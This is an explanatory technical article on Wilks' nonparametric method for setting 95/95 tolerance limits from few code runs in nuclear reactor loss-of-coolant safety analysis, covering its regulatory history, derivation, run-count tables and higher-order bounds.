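# Wilks' method for setting 95/95 tolerance limits from a small number of runs

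## Why reactor safety analysis needed a bound from few runs

Wilks' method uses a small random sample to put an upper bound on most of a distribution. The analyst takes the largest sample value, or one of the largest, as the bound, and needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. The American mathematician Samuel Wilks published the idea in 1941 with factory production in mind. Nuclear engineers now use it to show that a reactor would stay within its safety limits during an accident, sometimes with as few as 59 simulations. The same arithmetic applies to failure rates estimated from a few tests, including tests of AI systems.

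### A slow code with many uncertain inputs

Wilks' method came into reactor analysis through the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe in the cooling circuit breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so its metal tubes, called cladding, heat up. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which weakens the metal and releases hydrogen. The emergency core cooling system has to get water back to the fuel before the cladding gets too hot or reacts too much. In the US, 10 CFR 50.46, listed in the eCFR as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Four more criteria cover oxidation, hydrogen, the shape of the core and long-term cooling.

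Engineers use computer code to simulate a break in a reactor's main pipe, since nobody tests one on a working power station. The code divides the reactor into small volumes and advances in short time steps, solving equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. A run is one execution of the code with one set of inputs. The only output considered here from each run is a single number, the peak cladding temperature.

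Engineers know many of the inputs only roughly, such as how well the fuel conducts heat, how fast water leaves through the break, and how long the pumps take to start. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) lists 46 uncertain inputs for a fairly small break in a 1,000-megawatt plant. Trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each input would take 2<sup>46</sup> runs, or about 70 trillion.

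Random sampling avoids that explosion. Mendizábal Sanz (2024) describes the steps in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from the Spanish nuclear regulator. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws one value for every input at random, runs the code, and repeats. If the draws are independent and come from the same distributions each time, the results form a simple random sample of the code's possible outputs. With a fast code, the analyst could repeat this enough times to see the whole distribution. Accident codes are slow, and the runs take up most of the computing effort, so in practice the analyst has to draw conclusions about the upper tail from a few dozen results.

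### What a 95/95 bound means

Suppose an analyst makes 59 runs and the highest peak cladding temperature among them is 1,950 °F. The 95th percentile of the full distribution is the temperature that 95% of results would fall below if the analyst could make an unlimited number of runs. The analyst needs to know whether that percentile is below the acceptance limit, the maximum value a regulator allows for the calculated quantity, which here is 2,200 °F.

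The natural estimate of the 95th percentile from 59 runs is the third largest result, since 56 of the 59 values, or 94.9%, lie below it. But it is a poor bound for a regulator to accept. If many analysts each made their own 59 runs, about 43% of them would get a third largest value below the true percentile by chance.

A tolerance limit is defined by two percentages, coverage and confidence. The coverage of a bound is the share of the distribution that lies below it. If 97% of all possible runs would stay below 1,950 °F, the coverage of 1,950 °F is 97%. The analyst never learns this figure, because it depends on the full distribution. Confidence is the share of repeated samples in which the procedure gives a bound with at least the required coverage. A 95/95 tolerance limit has at least 95% coverage with at least 95% confidence, and 59 is the smallest number of runs for which the largest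 result can serve as that limit.

The plant passes because the tolerance limit, 1,950 °F, is below 2,200 °F. The analyst can state with 95% confidence that the exceedance probability, the chance that a new run would give a result above 2,200 °F, is below 5%. The 95% confidence describes the procedure, which gives a bound that covers at least 95% of the distribution in at least 95% of samples. It is not the probability that this particular bound is right, because the bound either covers 95% of the distribution or does not.

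### From worst-case assumptions to random samples

For years analysts avoided the sampling problem by calculating pessimistically. In a conservative analysis, they set the important inputs and models to values that make the accident worse, do one or a few runs, and compare the result with the limit. In January 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work passed to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a year later, prescribed assumptions of this kind in Appendix K. This approach needs few runs, but it doesn't show how large the margin is. In one case in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988), removing five of the assumptions one after another lowered the later temperature peak by about 700 °F. Pessimistic inputs also do not guarantee a bound, at least when the code itself is realistic. *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice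 in Safety Assessment* (Glaeser, 2010) compared such a calculation with a full uncertainty analysis for a German reactor. The conservative temperature covered the peak but fell below the 95/95 limit during part of the accident. A realistic analysis, usually called best estimate plus uncertainty, uses models designed to predict as accurately as possible and adds an allowance for what the analyst does not know, which takes many runs to calculate.

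The statistics for setting a bound from few runs already existed. Walter Shewhart, who founded statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had asked how a manufacturer could set tolerances for mass-produced parts after measuring only some of them. This is easy if the measurements follow a normal distribution, but production data need not. In 1941 Wilks worked out how large a sample must be for its extreme values to enclose a chosen share of all production with a chosen probability, for any continuous distribution. The sample size does not depend on why the parts vary, so a reactor analyst needs no more runs for 46 uncertain inputs than for six.

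US law began to allow realistic analysis in 1988. Licensees could still use Appendix K, but those who chose realistic models had to quantify the uncertainty. Boyack and colleagues reported in October 1988 that the NRC had approved the final rule that August, and the amendment history of 10 CFR 50.46 gives 16 September 1988 as the publication date. Glaeser puts the change in 1989, as do Yu and colleagues, probably because the NRC's guidance on how to comply, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157), appeared in May 1989.

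In the first US demonstration, which did not use Wilks' method, Boyack and colleagues simulated a large break in a Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops. They fitted response surfaces, which are simple formulas that stand in for the code, to 184 calculated peak temperatures, and then drew 50,000 random samples from the formulas. For the first temperature peak, they varied seven inputs. The 95% value for that peak was 1,447 °F, or 1,557 °F after corrections for effects that the code handled badly or that they had left out, in one case to save money. Similar corrections raised a later peak from 1,336 °F to 1,572 °F, which became the final figure, more than 600 °F below the limit. The demonstration showed that analysts could quantify the uncertainty of such a calculation. But using fitted formulas took a great deal of preparatory work to shorten the list of inputs, and the quality of the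 fit limited the accuracy of the final figure.

According to Glaeser, who worked at the German safety institute GRS, the institute was the first to propose using order statistics (sample values identified by their rank) for reactor codes. Vendors followed, and the NRC licensed a method of this type from the French company AREVA in 2003 and one from Westinghouse, called ASTRUM, in 2004. Westinghouse had relied on response surfaces until then. The change offered financial benefits as well as convenience, because realistic analysis revealed large margins below the temperature limit and many utilities then applied to run their reactors at higher power.

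### Where the two 95s come from

10 CFR 50.46 requires only "a high level of probability" that the results would not exceed the criteria, and it does not specify either 95. The first comes from Regulatory Guide 1.157, in which the NRC staff accept a 95% probability level to be consistent with what they had already accepted for other thermal-hydraulic quantities, most notably the margin to the point at which steam blankets a fuel rod and stops water from cooling it. The staff carried over this engineering convention rather than deriving the figure from a target for public risk.

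The second 95, the confidence level, came into use later. In the guide's approach, the analyst chooses a distribution for the peak temperature, justifies the choice with data, and calculates the 95% point. For a normal distribution, the staff suggest adding two standard deviations to the mean. The exact 95th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the difference is a rough allowance for not knowing the distribution well. The staff note that other techniques may need confidence levels, which are "not required" in theirs. Wilks' method needs one because it assumes no distribution from which to calculate the 95% point, and a bound from 59 runs has no meaning until the analyst states how often such bounds fail. Once vendors adopted order statistics, they had to state a confidence level, and 95% became the standard choice. In 2026, Yu and colleagues still described 95/95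 as the common practice.

The eCFR text of 17 July 2026 still has the 1988 wording on probability, and the section was last amended in August 2007. In July 2025 the NRC (2025) denied a petition to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% for small breaks and 10% for large ones. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2013) found the guide still in its original version and noted issues for a future revision.

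In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broader revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, following a presidential order of May 2025. It would set numerical thresholds for deciding which accidents a plant's design must withstand. Licensees could also propose risk-informed alternatives to existing acceptance criteria, and could change some calculation methods without prior NRC review if they ran an approved programme for checking their models and quantifying uncertainty. The list of major provisions has no separate item on 10 CFR 50.46, though the risk-informed alternatives could open a way around its fixed limits. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave target dates of April for the proposal and 23 November for the final rule, so the proposal came about three months late. It was evidently still pending on 28 October, when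 gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different and narrower rule as the first major reactor-rule change to become final under the order.

### Why regulators accept a 5% exceedance probability

The 5% chance of exceeding a safety limit applies only after a pipe has broken, and large breaks are very rare. Idaho National Laboratory's *DEGB Technical Assessment* (2026), which supports easing the requirements for large breaks, describes the probability of a complete break in the main coolant piping as "extremely low", even in an earthquake. If, purely for illustration, a plant had such a break once in 100,000 years of operation and 5% of those accidents exceeded the 2,200 °F limit, a break would lead to temperatures above the limit once in two million years.

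The NRC staff apply the same 95% level to small breaks, which they acknowledge are more likely, so rarity is not the only reason for it. They argue that the risk from a small break depends mostly on whether equipment works and operators recognise what is happening, which makes the uncertainty of the calculation matter much less.

The 5% chance of exceeding the limit also applies to a pessimistic scenario. Mendizábal Sanz explains that analysts usually search first for the break size and position that give the highest cladding temperature, then hold these fixed while they sample the remaining inputs. They must also assume the most damaging single failure in the safety systems, and they set operating conditions at or near their licensed limits. Most real accidents would be milder than the one calculated, so the overall chance of exceeding the limit after a break should be well below 5%.

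Yu and colleagues estimated a 0.9998 probability that the temperature stays below the limit. They weighted three cases by their likelihood in plant data: both high-pressure injection trains work (95.84%), only one works (4.04%), or the plant has to rely on low-pressure injection alone (0.12%). None of their simulations with high-pressure injection exceeded the limit. With low-pressure injection alone, the probability of exceeding it was about 17%. They set the limit at 600 °C, half the usual value, because their coarse model of the core cannot resolve local hot spots. These figures are based on a small set of chosen input values and have no confidence level, so they give a rough sense of scale but cannot replace a bound.

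The acceptance limit also adds some margin, because regulators set it below the point at which they expect serious damage. A calculated 2,210 °F would therefore violate the limit, but it would not mean that the core had melted.

All this makes the 5% reasonable within the present system, but the justification depends on that system's pessimistic assumptions, which US regulators have been trying to relax for two decades. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed a voluntary alternative to the existing analysis. Twenty years later, the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* set out principles for treating breaks at certain locations as too unlikely to count among the accidents a plant must be designed for. The NRC said its 2026 proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Some of that conservatism may well be unnecessary, but a 5%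 exceedance probability for the worst break, with a safety system already out of action, is a much smaller risk than 5% across the whole range of realistic accidents. A regulator who moved from one to the other would need a new justification for the 5%.

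## Why 59 runs are enough for a first-order bound

A first-order bound is the largest result in the sample, so it fails only when every result lies below the true 95th percentile. A single run in the top 5% of the distribution makes the bound valid. The number of runs an analyst needs therefore depends only on how likely a sample is to miss the top 5%.

### The calculation

Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, because that is what the percentile means. Two independent runs both fall below it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and n runs all fall below it with probability 0.95<sup>n</sup>. The confidence is the chance that this does not happen:

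confidence = 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>

A sample of 20 runs contains, on average, one result from the top 5%, but some samples contain two or three and many contain none. The formula gives a confidence of only 64% for 20 runs, so more than a third of analysts who stopped there would get a bound that was too low. Confidence reaches 94.90% at 58 runs and 95.15% at 59, so 59 is the smallest number that meets the 95/95 standard.

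For other levels, the analyst replaces 0.95 with the required coverage and solves for n:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(coverage)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both percentages enter as decimals. For 95/95 the right-hand side is 58.404, and the analyst has to round up. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derive the same formula but round to the nearest whole number. They get 58, while noting that engineers use 59. The difference in confidence is tiny, but 58 runs still fall short of the standard, and the same rounding leaves five of the nine first-order counts in their table one run too low. Rounding up gives these numbers:

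| Coverage | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), which applies the formula outside reactor analysis, also has 59, 299 and 459.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than raising the coverage. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at 95% coverage takes 31 more runs, because each run cuts the remaining chance of missing the top 5% of results by a twentieth. Going from 95% to 99% coverage at 95% confidence takes 240 more, because results in the top 1% are five times rarer than results in the top 5%, so the sample has to be about five times larger to include one. At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by the share of the distribution that the bound may leave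 uncovered, which gives 60 for a share of 5% and 300 for 1%.

Making somewhat more runs than necessary raises the confidence but does not allow a less extreme bound. With 80 runs, for example, the second largest value does not qualify as a 95/95 limit, so the analyst has to use the largest, which gives 98.3% confidence instead of the required 95%. The bound has to be one of the sample values, so it is often more extreme than necessary, which *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes as a major limitation of Wilks' method.

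### Why the distribution and the inputs drop out

The calculation uses no temperatures or other information about the reactor. A long tail of very high temperatures would raise the 95th percentile, but exactly 5% of results would still lie above it.

The formal version of this argument uses the distribution function F, which gives the share of all possible results at or below a given temperature. If 97% of runs would stay at or below 1,950 °F, then F(1,950) = 0.97. Applying F to a run's result converts its temperature to a position from 0 to 1. These positions are uniformly distributed because a position is 0.3 or less exactly when the temperature is at or below the 30th percentile, which happens 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other number between 0 and 1.

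So 59 independent runs of any code, with any continuous distribution of results, turn into 59 independent uniform numbers. The order stays the same, so the highest temperature becomes the largest of these numbers, which is the coverage of the bound. The analyst still cannot calculate this coverage, but needs only its probability distribution, which is the same for every code.

The same reasoning works for a bound of any rank. Suppose the analyst uses the k-th smallest of n results. For its coverage to be very close to some value u, k − 1 of the uniform numbers must lie below u, one must lie at u, and the other n − k must lie above it. The probability density of the coverage is therefore proportional to

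u<sup>k−1</sup> (1 − u)<sup>n−k</sup>

The coverage of the kth smallest of n results follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which has a mean of k/(n + 1). Mendizábal Sanz presents this distribution as the basis of Wilks' method. The largest of 59 results has k = 59, so its coverage follows a beta(59, 1) distribution with a mean of 98.3%. Half of all samples of 59 give a coverage above 98.8%, and one in 20 gives less than 95.05%.

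Analysts can get the same probabilities by counting. The k-th smallest result is above the 95th percentile when at most k − 1 runs fall below that percentile, and the chance of this is a sum of binomial probabilities. For example, the third largest of 59 results falls below the true percentile when the top 5% of the distribution contains no runs (probability 4.8%), one run (15.1%) or two runs (23.0%), which add up to its 43% failure rate.

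For the same reason, the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs. However many values an analyst draws before a run, the run produces one peak temperature, with one position between 0 and 1. The inputs help determine F, but the run count is the same for every F. The drawback is that the method bounds the output without showing which inputs affect it most.

The early proofs assumed that the results have a continuous probability density. Scheffé and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, showed that a continuous distribution function is enough, then modified the limits to hold for any distribution. The extension matters when many runs can give exactly the same value, such as zero oxidation whenever the cladding stays cool. The largest result is still a valid bound, with at least the stated confidence, provided that coverage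 includes results equal to it. If coverage included only results strictly below the bound and every run gave zero, the bound would be zero and none of the distribution would be covered.

### The same test as a count of failures

Suppose the analyst records only whether each run exceeded 2,200 °F. The largest of the 59 results is at or below 2,200 °F exactly when no run exceeded it. A plant that passes based on its tolerance limit therefore also passes a test that requires zero exceedances in 59 runs.

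The count leads to a bound on the exceedance probability, called the Clopper-Pearson limit after C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1934, seven years before Wilks' paper. The method rejects any exceedance probability so high that the observed number of exceedances, or fewer, would occur less than 5% of the time. If the exceedance probability is p, then all 59 runs stay within the limit with probability (1 − p)<sup>59</sup>. For p = 2% this happens in 30% of samples, so a clean result gives no reason to reject 2%. For p = 10% it happens in only 0.2% of samples. The dividing line is the value of p for which the probability is exactly 5%:

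p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/59</sup> = 4.95%

With 59 clean runs, the limit is 4.95%, just under the 5% that the standard allows. With 58, it would be 5.03%, and the plant would fail.

If x of n runs exceed the limit, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of exceedance is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. One exceedance in 59 runs gives a bound of 7.8%, which is above the allowed 5%, so the plant fails, although a larger sample can allow for one exceedance. Even without exceedances, a much stronger claim requires many more runs. Pál and Makai calculated that 100 runs with no exceedances show with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of runs would stay within the limit.

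Mendizábal Sanz calls the two methods duals because each can be derived from the other, but they produce different quantities. The tolerance limit is a temperature. A bound of 1,950 °F is 250 °F below the acceptance limit and would also satisfy any other limit above 1,950 °F. The Clopper-Pearson limit is a probability, and it would be 4.95% whether the hottest of the 59 runs reached 1,950 °F or 2,190 °F. Its advantage is that it requires only a record of passes and failures, so it can also be used for tests of AI systems.

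### What the 95/95 statement means

Pál and Makai found misinterpretations of the formula in engineering practice. One easy mistake is to treat the largest result as an estimate of the 95th percentile. Pál and Makai estimate that percentile by the result whose rank is closest to 0.95n, which is the 56th of 59. The largest result is three places higher, and its coverage is typically nearer 99% than 95%. It is meant to overestimate the percentile, and *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a limit predicted with "some confidence that the estimate is conservative".

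How far the bound lies above the true 95th percentile depends on the tail of the distribution and on chance. Pál and Makai demonstrated this with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, whose 95th percentile was 27.7. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values and recorded the largest value in each. It was above the true percentile in 949 samples, the number the formula predicts for samples of 58, but the largest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect the confidence, but a long tail can put the bound far above the percentile. If an analyst compared two reactor designs by their largest results, the difference could easily be due to chance in the sampling.

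Future results can still exceed the largest result in a sample. Pál and Makai drew one sample before the other 1,000, and its largest value was 45.0. This was a very good bound, covering about 99.5% of possible results. Even so, 224 of the 1,000 later samples contained a higher value, because each had 58 chances to exceed it.

A sample may contain no exceedances even when the system can produce them. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with an imaginary device that has 2,500 possible states, a few of which violate a safety limit. Of 100 repeated samples of 90 states each, 45 contained no violations. The 95/95 standard permits this because it requires evidence that violations make up less than 5% of the distribution, not that they are impossible.

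Another misreading is to treat the 95% confidence, which describes the procedure, as the probability that a particular calculated bound is right. In the lognormal experiment, where the true distribution is known, the sample with the lowest maximum gives a bound of 22.6, although only 89% of the distribution lies below it. The sample with the highest maximum gives 132.3, which covers all but about one result in a million. An analyst with either sample would report the same 95% confidence, even though the first bound is too low and the second is far higher than necessary. Giving a probability for one particular bound takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about how likely different exceedance probabilities were before the runs.

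The next run has a 98.3% chance of staying below the largest of the first 59. It is equally likely to take any of the 60 places in a ranking of all 60 results, so its chance of being the highest is 1 in 60. The two percentages in the 95/95 limit do not merge into this probability.

If a regulator asked only for a 95% chance that the next run stays below the bound, 19 runs would be enough. But the largest of 19 results covers at least 95% of possible results in only 62% of samples. The bound would meet the requirement on average, because very high coverage in some samples would offset poor coverage in others. Mendizábal Sanz favours keeping coverage and confidence separate, mainly because this is stricter. That seems right for a licensing decision, since a plant's owner normally submits one analysis and the regulator cannot average over the samples the analyst might have drawn.

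### Why a two-sided interval needs 93 runs

Safety limits such as the one on cladding temperature have only one dangerous side, so a one-sided bound is enough. An analyst who wants to know the range of a code's predictions, perhaps to see whether it includes a measured value, needs both a lower and an upper bound. With 59 runs, the interval from the smallest result to the largest contains at least 95% of the distribution with only 80% confidence.

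The n results divide the scale from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, one below the smallest result, one above the largest, and the rest between neighbours. Tukey (1947), in *Non-Parametric Estimation II*, called such pieces statistically equivalent blocks. Their lengths differ within a sample, but no position tends to have a longer block than another. This is easier to picture if we bend the scale into a circle so that 0 and 1 meet. The meeting point and the n results are then n + 1 points scattered around the circle, and the gaps on either side of the meeting point tend to be neither longer nor shorter than the others.

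Coverage therefore depends only on the sample size and the number of blocks the analyst leaves out, not on which blocks they are. Murphy (1948) used this in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* to graph coverage for samples of up to 500. A one-sided upper bound leaves out only the block above the largest result, while an interval from the smallest result to the largest leaves out two blocks.

Since any two blocks behave alike, the calculation can use the two highest blocks instead of one at each end. Together they take up more than 5% of the scale when fewer than two runs land in the top 5%. The probability of that is the chance of no such runs plus the chance of exactly one:

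0.95<sup>n</sup> + n × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>n−1</sup>

For 59 runs the two terms are 4.8% and 15.1%, which add up to about 20% and leave a confidence of about 80%. The confidence rises to 94.79% at 92 runs and just over 95% at 93. A one-sided bound that uses the second largest result also needs 93 runs, because it too leaves out two blocks.

Some analysts want an equal-tailed interval, which has to extend both below the 2.5th percentile and above the 97.5th. The ordinary interval may leave out, for example, 4% of the distribution at one end and 1% at the other. Mendizábal Sanz gives 146 runs as the minimum for an equal-tailed interval at 95/95.

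Mendizábal Sanz also proposes a way to get an ordinary two-sided interval from 60 runs instead of 93. The analyst makes one run with every input at its central value, then 59 random runs, and measures how far each random result lies from the central one. These distances need only an upper bound, so the largest of the 59 is enough. The interval extends that far on both sides of the central result. It may be wider than the interval from 93 runs because the largest distance sets the width on both sides, even if all the extreme results lie on one. If the code responds very unevenly to its inputs, the central result may also fall far from the middle of the distribution, which widens the interval further.

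## Why higher orders need more runs and what they gain

A first-order bound depends on the highest result, which varies a lot from one sample to the next. With more runs, an analyst can use the second-highest result or a lower one and still meet the 95/95 standard. The extra runs take more computing time, but the bound usually lies closer to the true 95th percentile, and a safe plant is more likely to pass.

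### The general formula

Suppose the analyst uses the r-th largest of n results, so that r is the order. This value lies above the 95th percentile exactly when at least r runs land in the top 5% of the distribution. Each run lands there with probability 0.05, independently of the others, so exactly j of them do so with the binomial probability C(n, j) × 0.05<sup>j</sup> × 0.95<sup>n−j</sup>, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from n. The bound fails when j is less than r, and the standard allows this at most 5% of the time:

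Σ<sub>j=0</sub><sup>r−1</sup> C(n, j) × 0.05<sup>j</sup> × 0.95<sup>n−j</sup> ≤ 0.05

For r = 1 the sum has only one term, 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which gives 59 runs.

For r = 2 there are two ways to fail: either no run lands in the top 5%, or exactly one does.

At second order, the second-largest result is the upper bound, and it fails when no run or only one run falls in the top 5% of outcomes. The probability of failure is the same sum as for a first-order two-sided interval, so second order also needs 93 runs. With 93 runs, the chance of no run in the top 5% is 0.85% and the chance of exactly one is 4.15%, for a total just below 5%. Most failures therefore have exactly one run in the top 5%, and in those samples the largest result would have been a valid bound.

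Third order adds a term for exactly two runs in the top 5%. With 124 runs, the three terms are 0.17%, 1.13% and 3.65%, which add up to 4.95%. Mendizábal Sanz gives the run counts for the first five orders as 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181.

The first order takes 59 runs, and the next four add 34, 31, 29 and 28. The increments shrink because the number of runs in the top 5% of the output distribution varies less, relative to its average, in a larger sample. A sample of 59 has about three such runs on average, but the analyst can be 95% confident of only one. A sample of 181 has about nine on average, and the analyst can be 95% confident of five. At very high orders, each further order adds little more than 20 runs, since one run in 20 lands in the top 5% on average.

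The number of runs expected to lie in the tail is always larger than the order, by a factor of almost three at first order and just under two at fifth. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) nevertheless describes the order as this expected number.

### What happens to the bound

Average coverage falls from 98.3% for the largest of 59 results to 97.9% for the second largest of 93 and 97.6% for the third largest of 124, while the confidence stays at 95%. The higher-order bounds are therefore closer, on average, to the 95% coverage that the standard requires.

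Towards the end of a long tail, equal steps in coverage correspond to larger and larger steps in temperature, so these small differences in coverage can mean large differences in temperature. Most of the overestimate comes from the rare, very high bounds. The largest of 59 results covers more than 99.9% of the distribution in 5.7% of samples, and in those samples the analyst reports a temperature that fewer than one run in a thousand would reach. This happens in only 0.4% of samples at second order and 0.03% at third, because two or three runs, respectively, would have to land in the top thousandth.

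Mendizábal Sanz also compares bounds of different orders from independent samples. This calculation needs only the ranking of the results. The largest of 59 results is lower than the second largest of another 93 only if the two highest of all 152 results both come from the larger sample, which has a probability of (93/152) × (92/151), or 37%. The first-order bound is therefore higher 63% of the time. Against the third largest of 124, it is higher 69% of the time. A higher order makes a lower bound more likely but does not guarantee one.

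### How often a safe plant fails the test

Suppose a plant's true probability of exceeding the acceptance limit is 1%, well below the permitted 5%. If the bound is the largest result from 59 runs, the plant passes only if no run exceeds the limit. The probability of this is 0.99<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.55, so the test rejects this plant almost half the time.

At second order the plant can have one exceedance and still pass, because the second largest result would remain below the limit. The chance of no exceedances in 93 runs is 0.393 and the chance of exactly one is 0.369, which gives 0.76. At third order it can have two exceedances in 124 runs, and the probability of passing is 0.87. The same sum gives the other entries in this table:

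| Order | Runs | Exceedances allowed | Average coverage | Chance of passing if the true exceedance probability is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0 | 98.3% | 55% | 30% |
| 2 | 93 | 1 | 97.9% | 76% | 44% |
| 3 | 124 | 2 | 97.6% | 87% | 55% |
| 4 | 153 | 3 | 97.4% | 93% | 63% |
| 5 | 181 | 4 | 97.3% | 96% | 70% |

Mendizábal Sanz tabulates the chance of failing when the true probability is 1%. The table gives 24.2% for second order and 13.3% for third order, slightly higher than the binomial sums of 23.8% and 12.8%.

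A test that tolerates exceedances is no easier on unsafe plants than the first-order test, which tolerates none. The run counts are chosen so that a plant exactly on the borderline, with a true exceedance probability of 5%, passes about 5% of the time at every order. A plant with a true probability of 10% passes 0.2% of the time at first order, 0.06% at second and 0.02% at third. More runs separate good plants from bad ones more reliably, so a regulator has no statistical reason to prefer the 59-run test.

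How much the plant's owner gains depends on the margin. If the true exceedance probability is 0.1%, the plant passes 94% of the time with 59 runs and 99.6% of the time with 93. If it is 2%, the plant still fails 30% of the time even at fifth order. Higher orders are most useful between these cases, for instance after an increase in reactor power has used up part of the margin.

### Why 76 runs are more conservative than 59

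The permitted rank changes only at the critical counts of 59, 93, 124 and so on. Between these counts, each additional run can raise the bound. With 76 runs, average coverage rises to 98.7%, so the bound moves further from the true percentile. The plant with a true exceedance probability of 1% passes with probability 0.47, compared with 0.55 at 59 runs. At 92 runs the probability falls to 0.40. At 93 runs the analyst can use the second largest result, and the probability rises to 0.76.

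The same sawtooth pattern repeats at each order, with smaller swings. In Mendizábal Sanz's table, average coverage is 97.9% for 93 runs, rises to 98.2% for 108, and falls to 97.6% for 124. The extra runs raise the confidence, but they also take more computing time and give a higher bound, so it makes sense for an owner who needs only 95/95 to stop at a critical count.

Keeping the largest result of a sample that would permit a lower rank can put the bound far above the 95th percentile. Zhang, Szilard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparisons of Wilks’ and Monte Carlo Methods*, simulated a large break in a four-loop plant 1,023 times at each of three points in the fuel cycle. They divided each set into 11 groups of 93 and kept the largest result of each group, because they were judging oxidation as well as temperature. At 300 days the 95th percentile of peak cladding temperature was about 1,350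 K. The 11 bounds averaged 1,492 K, with a standard deviation of 72 K. The average bound was therefore above the present US limit of 2,200 °F (about 1,478 K), even though the percentile was almost 130 K below it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to Wilks' method and its small samples. Part of it comes from the choice of rank. For temperature alone, the second-largest value in each set of 93 runs would have been a valid 95/95 bound, while the largest gives 99.2% confidence.

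### Tests with a known distribution

The simplest way to compare orders is to sample from a distribution whose percentiles are known. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, did this at Idaho National Laboratory to help choose a method for a new thermal code for the Advanced Test Reactor. The existing code used 1,200 runs and assumed normally distributed results. The new one models heat flow in three dimensions, so each run takes more computation.

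For each order, they drew a sample of the required size from a standard normal distribution and recorded the bound, repeating this 10,000 times. The true 95th percentile is 1.645. The average bound was 2.313 at first order, 2.115 at second, 2.034 at third, 1.989 at fourth and 1.954 at fifth.

Their table lists the first-order value, 2.313, as the "99.97th" percentile. This must be a misprint, since 2.313 is at about the 98.96th percentile of a standard normal distribution and the other entries in the column are right. Even the corrected figure is higher than the average coverage of 98.3%, because coverage cannot go above 100%, so samples with low bounds pull the average down by more than samples with high bounds pull it up.

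Hallee and Metzroth give the excess as 40.6% of the true value at first order and 20.9% at fourth. Because they used a distribution centred on zero, these percentages do not carry over to temperatures. Measured in standard deviations, the excess falls from 0.67 to 0.34, and these values hold for any normal distribution. If peak temperatures were normal with a mean of 1,500 °F and a standard deviation of 100 °F, the 95th percentile would be 1,664 °F. The first-order bound would average 1,731 °F, about 4% too high, and the fourth-order bound would average 1,699 °F, about 2% too high.

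They recommended fourth order, with 153 runs, as the point where further orders bring diminishing returns. In their results, the largest drop in the average bound is 0.20 standard deviations, from first to second order, for 34 more runs. The next three steps lower it by 0.08, 0.045 and 0.035 for roughly 30 runs each. These figures give no particular reason to choose fourth order, and an analyst with slow runs could reasonably stop at second or third.

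A stricter standard requires more runs. In the tests at 99% coverage, the first five orders take 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 runs. The limit's average excess over the true 99th percentile falls from 0.55 standard deviations at first order to 0.25 at fifth.

### Tests with accident codes

Real codes need not give normally distributed results, so several groups have made thousands of runs, treated the 95th percentile of the whole set as the true value, and compared it with bounds from small batches. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014) made 3,500 runs of a large-break accident. Chung, Hwang and Bae had earlier described this kind of test for the APR1400, a Korean pressurised water reactor, in *Analysis of APR1400 LBLOCA and Uncertainty Quantification by Monte-Carlo Method*. They computed a first-order bound from every 59 runs, a second-order bound from every 93 and a third-order bound from every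 124. With 3,500 runs, this gives about 59, 37 and 28 bounds.

Lee and colleagues confirmed that the bounds have about the expected 5% risk of being too low. They also found that first-order bounds fluctuated by as much as the uncertainty in the temperature, and they recommended going above second order. A few dozen bounds are enough to show a spread this wide, but too few to check a 95% confidence level precisely, since only about three of the 59 first-order bounds should be too low.

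A conference paper on the same reactor, *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method*, reports that even the third-order formula gave a value nearly 100 K (180 °F) above the true percentile. Hallee and Metzroth's figures imply an average third-order excess of only about 33 K for normally distributed temperatures with a standard deviation of 85 K, which is typical of a later simulation of this reactor. An unlucky batch of runs or a long upper tail in the temperature distribution could explain the difference.

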